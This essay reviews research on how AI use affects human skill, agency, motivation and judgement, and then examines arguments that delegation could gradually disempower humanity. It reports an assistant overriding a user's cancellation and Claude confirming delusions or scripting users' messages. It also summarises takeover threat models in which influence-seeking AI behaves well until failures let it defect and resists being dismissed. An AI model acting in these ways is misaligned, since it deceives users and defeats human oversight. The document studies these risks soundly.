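The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. This is a fall of six percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

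Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software, so something else may have changed. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed in sex and sedation rates, and that adjusting for such differences may not fully remove their effect. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could greatly affect what the doctors found. The study included too few examinations to tell whether most of the doctors got worse or only a few. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* surveyed the research on doctors' reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

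A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate after using the software was no better or worse than before. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

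The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software in some of their examinations, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary. Doctors may search the screen less thoroughly when they expect software to do it. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such software, and a habit like that might fade soon after the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have lost little skill because the software hadn't helped them and they may not have relied on it. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

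Even a lasting loss would not necessarily harm patients. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight points. Suppose the software adds eight points when it is on and costs six when it is off. If *p* is the share of examinations that use it, patients do better overall when

8p > 6(1 − p)

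This is true if *p* is above about 43%. The calculation is only illustrative, because the figures come from different places and Zhou's own hospital found no gain from the software. But it shows why losing unaided skill matters most where the machine is often unavailable.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but add that this doesn't help someone who needs the skill immediately. Some parts of a skill last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed. A nurse who hasn't ranked patients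 for a year might likewise take blood pressure as well as ever but be slow to see which of forty people is getting worse.

### People who are still learning

Beginners who delegate a task have no earlier skill to recover. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone had 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the group that had the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where both researchers worked on the study.

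The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster on average, but all of them finished, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest for questions about finding faults in code. This matters for supervision, because a person who checks a machine's code needs above all to recognise when it is wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned from their own mistakes. Those programmers typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with the assistant.

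Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
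| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. So the loss seems to have occurred only among people who let the assistant do their thinking. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny. The randomized comparison between having and not having AI is much stronger evidence, though it covers one library, one hour and a quiz on the same day. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do more of the work by themselves to have a larger effect.

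Other studies point the same way and have similar weaknesses. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last part. People asked more often when help cost less. The first part measured their initial skill, but people who were finding the puzzles hard would have had more reason to ask, so the help itself may not explain why they did worse.

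*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This pattern didn't hold for users on the rosters of two elite competitions, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who shifted more towards AI use even performed better without it. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to practise more, while others used it to avoid practising. But these competitions admit people who are already skilled, so the elite users' results don't show that AI helped them.

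A review by Stanford researchers found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education could test cause and effect (reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, Education Week, November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This evidence falls well short of showing that AI ruins students' minds or that AI tutors will transform schools.

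It is fairly well established that people can produce good work with AI and be no better, or even worse, at doing it alone afterwards. It is not known whether whole professions are losing skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Experiments can test what people have learned, but only in small groups. AI companies' records cover millions of users, but show only what people did with the tool, not what they could do without it. A hospital could measure this for its own new nurses by testing them without AI once a year.

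### Feeling in charge of an automated system

Psychologists call the apparent shortening of time between a voluntary action and its effect *intentional binding*. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues asked people to press a key, which produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. People judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later than it was and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval they perceived was

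250 − 15 − 46 = 189 milliseconds

When the researchers instead made people's fingers twitch by stimulating their brains with a magnet, the shifts reversed, and the interval seemed to last about 308 milliseconds. The method is useful because it doesn't require asking people whether they feel in charge, a question they may answer as they think they should.

People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, which is called intentional binding. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, a 2012 paper by Bruno Berberian and colleagues, measured this in a small group of volunteers who supervised a simulated aircraft and avoided obstacles. At the lowest level of automation, the volunteers decided what to do and did it themselves. At higher levels, the computer took over more of the work. As it did, the binding weakened and the volunteers reported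 feeling less in control.

This is good evidence that automation can weaken the sense of agency, but people's weaker sense of control may have been accurate, because those who did less had less control. There is also some doubt about what binding measures. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that intervals seemed shorter even when people watched a machine press the button, which suggests that binding depends on seeing one event cause another as well as on one's own intention. The same doubt applies to the newest experiments, by Didion and colleagues, in which binding extended only to a computer's first response to an instruction.

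These tasks were all short, and nobody has shown that working with AI agents for months weakens a person's sense of agency in the rest of their life.

*When History Overrides Intent* describes an experiment by Wei Yang that tested whether people carried out their own decisions. The 360 participants worked with an AI assistant that had formed an impression of the user from earlier exchanges. In one version, the assistant openly resisted an instruction to cancel something. Fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent said what they had asked for. In another version, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the arrangement. Of these participants, 75% sent it, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Those 11 completed an action they hadn't chosen. Others may have decided that suspending was a better idea, so the 75% doesn't measure how many people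 lost control. The open refusal, though more annoying, left people's decisions intact.

### Motivation and ownership

A tool can make people's work duller without harming their sense of control. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. The tasks were ordinary office writing, such as a performance review for a subordinate. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone (Fortune, 2025).

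Wu and colleagues found that people did better work with ChatGPT, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task without it. They also found the second task more boring and had less intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake). In a Harvard Business Review article, the researchers reported that boredom rose by 20% and intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average. Yet people's sense of control *rose* when they returned to working alone, so sense of control and interest in the work need to be measured separately.

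This is a short-term effect. Switching to a harder way of working may be unpleasant just as walking is tedious after driving, and the experiments don't show how people feel after a week. In a real job, people also seldom have to alternate between tasks with ChatGPT and tasks without it, though a nurse whose model is often out of service would.

For professionals, lower effort may be a reasonable choice. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) examines illustrators who worked with generative AI. The AI produced a decent picture quickly, but further hours of work improved it much less than usual. Many of the illustrators stopped early and accepted a lower final quality. When extra hours add little, stopping is sensible for someone paid by the picture, and doesn't necessarily mean they have stopped caring about their craft. The client gets a worse picture, but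 an employer who wanted excellent work could pay for it.

Feeling that a piece of work is one's own is a separate matter. In 2023 Fiona Draxler and colleagues reported two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, on personal texts that an AI had written in the participant's style or with the participant's help. People tended not to feel that they owned these texts, but they also didn't publicly name the AI as an author, a pattern the researchers called the *ghostwriter effect*. They were more willing to credit a ghostwriter they believed to be human than an AI. *The convergence paradox*, which summarises such experiments, reports that the feeling of ownership returns only as people contribute more to the work themselves.

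Students describe something similar in *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*. Those who handed their assignments to AI felt that they knew the content less well and had less control over the reasoning, while those who set the goals, judged the AI's output and revised it in their own voice still felt that the work was theirs. Both findings rest on self-reports, and students who say they revised carefully may want to think well of themselves. Still, the findings fit Borgmann's point about work that involves a person. For example, a son who asks an AI for three openings for his father's eulogy, dislikes them all and writes his own has lost very little.

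### Handing over one's own judgement

Writing a eulogy with help is a limited kind of delegation. People also ask AI systems what to believe and whether to leave their husbands. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm from this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

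1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements aren't authentically her own;
3. her actions don't fit her values.

By this definition, losing a skill isn't a loss of power in itself. A sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still go where he wants with satellite navigation. Stiegler would disagree, but the definition lets us ask whether dependence has led people away from what they care about.

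Researchers can't read a stranger's values from a single conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had Claude models rate this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or offered invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

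About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account.

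Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of harm to users. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018%, or about 270, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some users who had sent messages Claude drafted came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These counts are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the AI.

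In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were approved of more often than average. Approval was well below average when users showed regret about their actions or value judgements, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training a model simply to please its users could therefore make this problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward program that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering ones.

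The ratings don't show that people prefer to be disempowered. They apply to whole conversations and come from users who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The severity figures are also rough. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude's labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, a labeller could meet that standard while calling every moderate case severe. The study looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who asks for a script today will ask for more of them next year. Rates increased in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving ratings may have changed.

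The study shows that a few people hand over judgements they later wish they had kept, but that most conversations with Claude do not involve this.

### Researchers whose problems AI solved

Whether people still find their work worth doing is harder to measure than their skill or sense of agency. Penn State describes an experiment with about 270 professionals in which those who copied and pasted an AI's answers came to doubt their skills and find the work meaningless. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that people could be less satisfied and produce worse work when they had a passive role in the early creative stages, and that better writers could suffer more from being left out. These findings concern short assignments in which people had little to do. Mathematicians and computer scientists faced something more serious in 2026, when AI began to solve problems to which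 some of them had devoted their careers.

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination that computer scientists had sought for decades. The researchers wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the work.

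This is close to the achievement gap that Danaher and Nyholm described, and here the people who lost the credit said so themselves. But the work they kept isn't trivial. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases, many mathematicians were dissatisfied. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that they had few doubts about whether the theorem was true, but wanted to understand why. If understanding is the aim, someone who turns a machine's proof into one that people can follow is doing mathematics. Terence Tao did this in July 2026, when he published what he called a "digestion" of an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. People can sometimes add to the result too. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof by an Anthropic model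 that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who discussed the spanning tree paper in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also wrote about a proof in quantum computing that Yupan Liu had used AI to help produce. It would have been one of the top results of 2025, but Aaronson had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared. Liu's contribution might be as large as ever, but a remarkable theorem attracts less attention when there are several every week. Premises about effort and credit don't cover this loss of attention, which comes from the number of results. It may also be less lasting, since people could start to care about other things, such as which questions are worth asking.

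These remarks show how a few prominent researchers saw their work within weeks or months of the events. They aren't a survey, and a doctoral student whose thesis problem an AI solved in an afternoon may feel differently from a professor with a secure job. She also couldn't easily take comfort in verifying and simplifying if AI did that better too.

### What Go players learned

Professional Go players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The study used a strong Go program to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move and compared this with the chance after the program's own choice. If a player's move gave her a 52% chance and the program's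 choice would have given her 55%, her move was three percentage points worse. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these were better than new moves had been in the past.

The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training could have contributed to the improvement. Because a program judged the moves, a player who memorised the openings a program usually plays would score better even without understanding them. But programs like these beat every human, so players who learn to play more like them do get better at winning. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people inevitably decline when a machine surpasses them.

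The improvement in Go players' moves doesn't show that the players were happier. Lee Sedol retired while others were improving, and a player can make better moves while feeling that the game has lost some of its point. The improvement doesn't conflict with the experiments on programmers either. Professional Go players use AI to study, but the rules make them play alone and their income depends on how well they do it, so they have a strong reason to find out why a program recommends a move. A nurse who never has to rank patients without the model can get through every shift without asking why it ranked one patient above another.

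## Can many small delegations add up to a loss of collective control?

If one nurse stops asking why a model ranks patients as it does, it makes almost no difference to her country. But if managers, officials, soldiers and journalists also hand over their judgement, each for a sensible reason, people may collectively lose influence that nobody meant to give up. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process *gradual disempowerment* and argued that it could become permanent even if no machine ever tried to seize power.

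### Being needed

Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
2. AI will increasingly do these things better or more cheaply than people can.
3. Competition rewards the firms and governments that delegate most, and those that hold back lose ground.
4. When people lose influence in one area, they become less able to defend it in the others.
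5. People will therefore gradually lose influence over their societies, perhaps until they can't regain it.

In February 1917 the Tsar's government ordered soldiers in Petrograd to fire on protesting crowds. Some obeyed, but much of the garrison mutinied within days, and the Tsar abdicated. Automated police would not have mutinied. Taxes can protect people in a similar way, because a government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Many political scientists think oil-rich governments answer less to their citizens because they can do without those taxes.

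Being needed isn't enough, though. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no right to stop working. It may not be necessary either. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found the oil, so good institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army, and nobody knows how a state would treat citizens it didn't need at all.

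Competition can make delegation more common even if no firm changes its methods. Suppose firms that leave most decisions to AI have 10% of a market, and their sales grow by 20% a year relative to everyone else's. They will have half the market after about 12 years and 90% after about 24.

The advantage of delegating has to be real, however. Chin and colleagues describe an AI assistant that the payments company Klarna said did the work of 700 customer service agents. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes instead of eleven, but service in unusual cases got much worse, and Klarna's chief executive promised to hire people again. Klarna quickly found that it had delegated too much, and it could easily change course because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

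People who lose influence in one area can often use another to win it back, for instance by voting for laws that protect their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder. People without wages can't strike and have less money for campaigns, while a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will hesitate to restrict them. If AI systems also write and select most of what people read, they will influence what voters want. Because each loss makes the others harder to reverse, several separate losses could add up to a catastrophe. This part of the argument is the hardest to test, because no society has yet lost its influence in all these areas at once.

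### Losing the ability to tell

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a related decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that people can measure quickly from goals they can't. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

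Institutions will try to use this power by choosing measures that stand in for what they care about. A police force might aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and eventually achieve both by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to do good with the money, while their advisers deceive them about the results. For a while, people will notice such problems and improve the measures. Christiano fears that improving the measures will become too hard for human reasoning, and that people will hand the job to systems that also pursue something easy to measure.

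Police forces have manipulated performance measures without AI. In 2014 inspectors compared police records in England and Wales with callers' accounts and found that forces had failed to record about 19% of reported crimes. Recording later improved. The case supports Christiano's view of what institutions do with targets, but it also shows that an independent check can correct the problem, and his prediction depends on such checks failing too.

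Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while. He also expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Winner's reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit their means, could have a similar result. In Christiano's scenario, though, people may keep their old ends and be unable to tell that nobody is pursuing those goals.

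The gradual decline in human control could also end in a sudden loss of it. Training may produce some systems that seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour gains them more of it. If a war or cyberattack made many automated systems fail at once, and people could no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems would have no further reason to cooperate. Military systems might then stop carrying out generals' orders.

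Christiano describes what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each system served its owner faithfully, because the owners would still compete with one another. Better training might therefore prevent much of what Christiano fears without removing the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Decisions that the public can't contest

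People could also lose their say in public decisions even as those decisions improve. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in making them. He argues that a state may legitimately force people to obey only if they can participate in its decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens this legitimacy by making both harder.

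Suppose a tax office uses a model to choose whom to investigate. Citizens might know that it picks the people most likely to be cheating, but Danaher thinks they should also be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its choices, because the state has power over them. They needn't follow every detail. Secrecy laws and machine learning both make this scrutiny harder. So does the habit of adding each new algorithm to many older ones, because the combined system can become too complex for anyone to understand, like the large programs Weizenbaum described.

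Danaher doesn't conclude that people should abandon such systems. A model can find tax evasion that an understaffed office would miss, and a carefully built one might treat minorities more fairly than officials do. He considers several ways to keep people involved, including human review, and doubts that any one would be enough, though a combination might be.

His standard may seem too high, since few citizens understand their country's tax law even now. They rely on lawyers, journalists and opposition parties to understand it and object on their behalf. A more realistic requirement is that someone independent of the government can understand a decision well enough to contest it. This would still rule out a model that no expert could explain or test. It would also have helped the Dutch parents whom officials wrongly treated as benefit fraudsters.

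### The four requirements at the scale of humanity

The claim that humanity is losing control is vague, partly because no one has ever been in charge of humanity. Chin and colleagues make it more precise by applying their four requirements for control to humanity as a whole. Humanity's goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another, and sometimes come from institutions such as the United Nations.

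The process of setting and resetting goals is slow, and Chin and colleagues think the slowness may be useful because it gives people time to see whether a new goal is good for them. Delegation could weaken this process without anyone announcing a change. If thousands of organisations adopt strategies that AI systems recommend, and those systems favour revenue or market share because these are easy to measure, the organisations' official aims may drift away from what their members value, even if no single decision looks wrong.

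*Sensing, deciding and acting.* Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer as an example of success. Scientists found that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has begun to recover. The discovery shows why it helps to have more than one way of sensing a problem. A NASA satellite had recorded the unusually low ozone levels over Antarctica, but its software flagged them as possible errors. NASA scientists were still checking them when a British team published ground measurements in 1985. If people come to rely on one automated source of information, there may be no independent measurements to compare it with.

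Societies have usually been able to meet disturbances because their institutions work in different ways and fail for different reasons. By late 2025, according to an estimate that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. A flaw in one company's models could therefore affect hospitals, banks and ministries on the same day. Regulators faced a similar problem with large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. They now require banks to hold more capital the more dangerous their failure would be, and they keep the highest category of capital requirements empty to deter any bank from growing into it.

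Systems that spread ideas should serve the people who hold those ideas. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, turning on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. This result didn't require anyone involved to want it. The effect's reach matters more here than its size, because a small shift in everyone's attitudes can change an election.

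These examples show parts of the process, but none shows that humanity has lost control overall. Chin and colleagues stress that people and organisations lose some control all the time, such as when they miss trains or lose elections. They think the important distinction is between failures a society can absorb and failures that grow until it can't recover.

### When AI builds its successors

If people lose the ability to direct how AI develops, they will find it harder to correct mistakes anywhere else. AI systems already do much of the work of developing AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based system that writes and tests programs, had cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

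AI agents can also complete increasingly long tasks by themselves. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of these tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is almost an elevenfold increase every two years. If the amount of AI-written code at a laboratory grew at that rate while the number of reviewers and their speed stayed the same, the share they could read would fall by about 90% in two years.

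People at these laboratories still choose which models to build and when to release them, but they rely on tests that AI may have helped to write and summaries of results they haven't seen in full. They could end up like the hospital manager who sets the targets for a queue she can't check. Amazon may have had a minor version of this problem in March 2026. Chin and colleagues report that after the company cut many office jobs and told most of its engineers to use its own AI coding agent, its online shop failed several times within days. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, though Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

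Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that disempowerment is permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. People can delegate a great deal without losing control as long as they can overrule a system, replace it and reform the institutions around it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano gave two reasons why people might lose these options once they have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees: they would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

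Only the second reason requires AI systems to resist. Even if they don't, dependence can become irreversible if people would take longer to rebuild their own ability than they can manage without the machine. This is why the hospital needs to keep some nurses in practice.

Lost knowledge is sometimes worth the cost of recovering it. When the United States wanted to refurbish some nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it had few records of how to make one of their materials, known as Fogbank, and most of the people who had made it were gone. Engineers worked out the process again, but this delayed the programme and cost tens of millions of dollars. They had time, and the rest of their industry still worked. AI development is probably still in a similar position, because many of the people who built earlier models with much less automated help are still working, though that may no longer be true in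 twenty years.

### Would people notice and stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that power could become concentrated in a few hands. But it finds little reason to think that even the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies would lose power, if they had worked out how to make AI do what they want. It argues that these leaders could ask truthful and extremely capable AI assistants whether they were heading for disaster, and the assistants would warn them before competition or cultural change went too far.

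This is a strong objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose influence, but it offers little comfort to those who still would. A warning also helps only if people can act on it together. Governments acted on the warning about ozone depletion, but in that case a few companies made most of the chemicals responsible and could develop substitutes. Governments have had authoritative reports on climate change since 1990, and annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. Slowing down an AI race looks more like the climate problem, because each side would have to give up something valuable and trust its rivals to do the same. Good advisers might help by designing agreements that each side could verify, which is a better reason for hope than the warning.

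Laws and ownership could also keep people in charge. If people own the machines, they can live on the profits without being needed as workers, and courts already protect the property of children and others who couldn't defend it themselves. But courts depend on someone to enforce their decisions. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but six years later soldiers drove most of the Cherokee from it. Legal rights seem to last when powerful people benefit from the same rules or fear the consequences of breaking them. Many people also own very little, so ownership would protect them only if governments spread it much more widely before those people lost the influence their votes and labour give them.

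AI may be able to do the new jobs that automation creates, which would make it different from earlier machines. About three-quarters of American workers were in farming in 1800, and fewer than 2% are now, yet ordinary people gained wealth and political power in between. Machines took over their old jobs but created new ones that only people could do. Economists point out that people can still find work when someone else is better at everything, because even the best worker has limited time. This guarantees them some work, but not a decent wage. If an AI system could do an hour of a nurse's work for ten cents, and hospitals could buy as much of its time as they liked, no hospital would pay her more than ten cents for that hour unless it wanted a person. Shortages of computing power or a preference for human nurses could keep her wage higher, so the outcome is uncertain.

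The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they think is happening, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. They may therefore organise against AI long before it makes them powerless. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change like this, caused by the expectation of powerful AI rather than by the AI itself.

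Hollywood's writers did something similar on a small scale in 2023. They went on strike for almost five months, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use it. They succeeded because the studios still needed them. Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without opposition is unlikely, but the strike also supports the first premise of the argument he criticises. Resistance works best while people are still needed, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they start early enough. Conflict could also speed up delegation, for example if a frightened government automates its army.

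### What experts expect and companies acknowledge

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 272 experts' estimates, made in late 2025, of how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. The study used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations carried on as before. If organisations took practical precautions, they still put it above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five.

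Loss of human agency is one of the 24 risks but not one of those five, so the experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% even with precautions. They worried more about some of the forces that could drive it. They put the chance of concentration of power causing a catastrophe above 10% even with precautions, and the chance of competition between developers or states causing one at 16.6% if nothing changed.

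These numbers don't measure the chance of permanent disempowerment. The experts could count a loss of $100 billion, less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, as catastrophic. Five years is also a short time for a process that is supposed to be gradual. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Still, the results show that concern about these risks extends well beyond a few theorists.

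The experts held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with the risks, and thought users and the public were most exposed to them. Companies have said little in public about their part. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues examined 539 documents, mostly annual reports and statements about AI, from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the 100 largest, 32% didn't acknowledge any risk from AI. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 didn't acknowledge any either.

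Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluing of human creativity. Loss of human agency wasn't among the five, and almost no company mentioned concentration of power or the dangers of racing to deploy AI. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue the wrong goals.

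The survey is weak evidence of what companies do, because they don't always disclose the risks they manage or act on the ones they disclose. It also leaves out several leading developers whose shares weren't publicly traded. Still, companies have little reason to report as a risk that their customers can no longer do without them, since investors may see this as good news. Mandatory reporting might help. When Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European firms.

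### Signs that the process is under way

Wider use of AI isn't by itself a sign of disempowerment. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, but this shows only that they are delegating more. Better indicators would measure whether people can still change course:

| Requirement of control | What to measure | Worrying result |
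|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | How soon automated agencies change what they do after a new law or election | The public changes its mind and little else changes |
| Sensing, deciding and acting | How often people check important figures without using AI, and what they find | Independent checks become rare, or find more errors |
| Capacity to meet disturbances | How long essential services take to recover in drills with AI switched off | Recovery takes longer every year |
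| Aligned parts | How much of national income and tax revenue comes from people's work | Both fall, and public services get worse as the economy grows |

No single result would settle whether people are losing collective control. Workers' share of income can fall because of trade or weak unions, and a service may do badly in its first drill only because nobody has practised. It would be more worrying if several indicators got worse together, especially if governments tried and failed to reverse the trend. AI laboratories could also report how much of the code behind a new model any person has read, and whether their staff could find a serious fault in it without help from earlier models.

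The drills would be easiest to start. A benefits office could process a random sample of claims without its model for one week a year, and publish how long this took and how often the results differed from the model's. If delegation kept growing but such offices could still work without their models, and people could still overturn automated decisions, that would be good evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.
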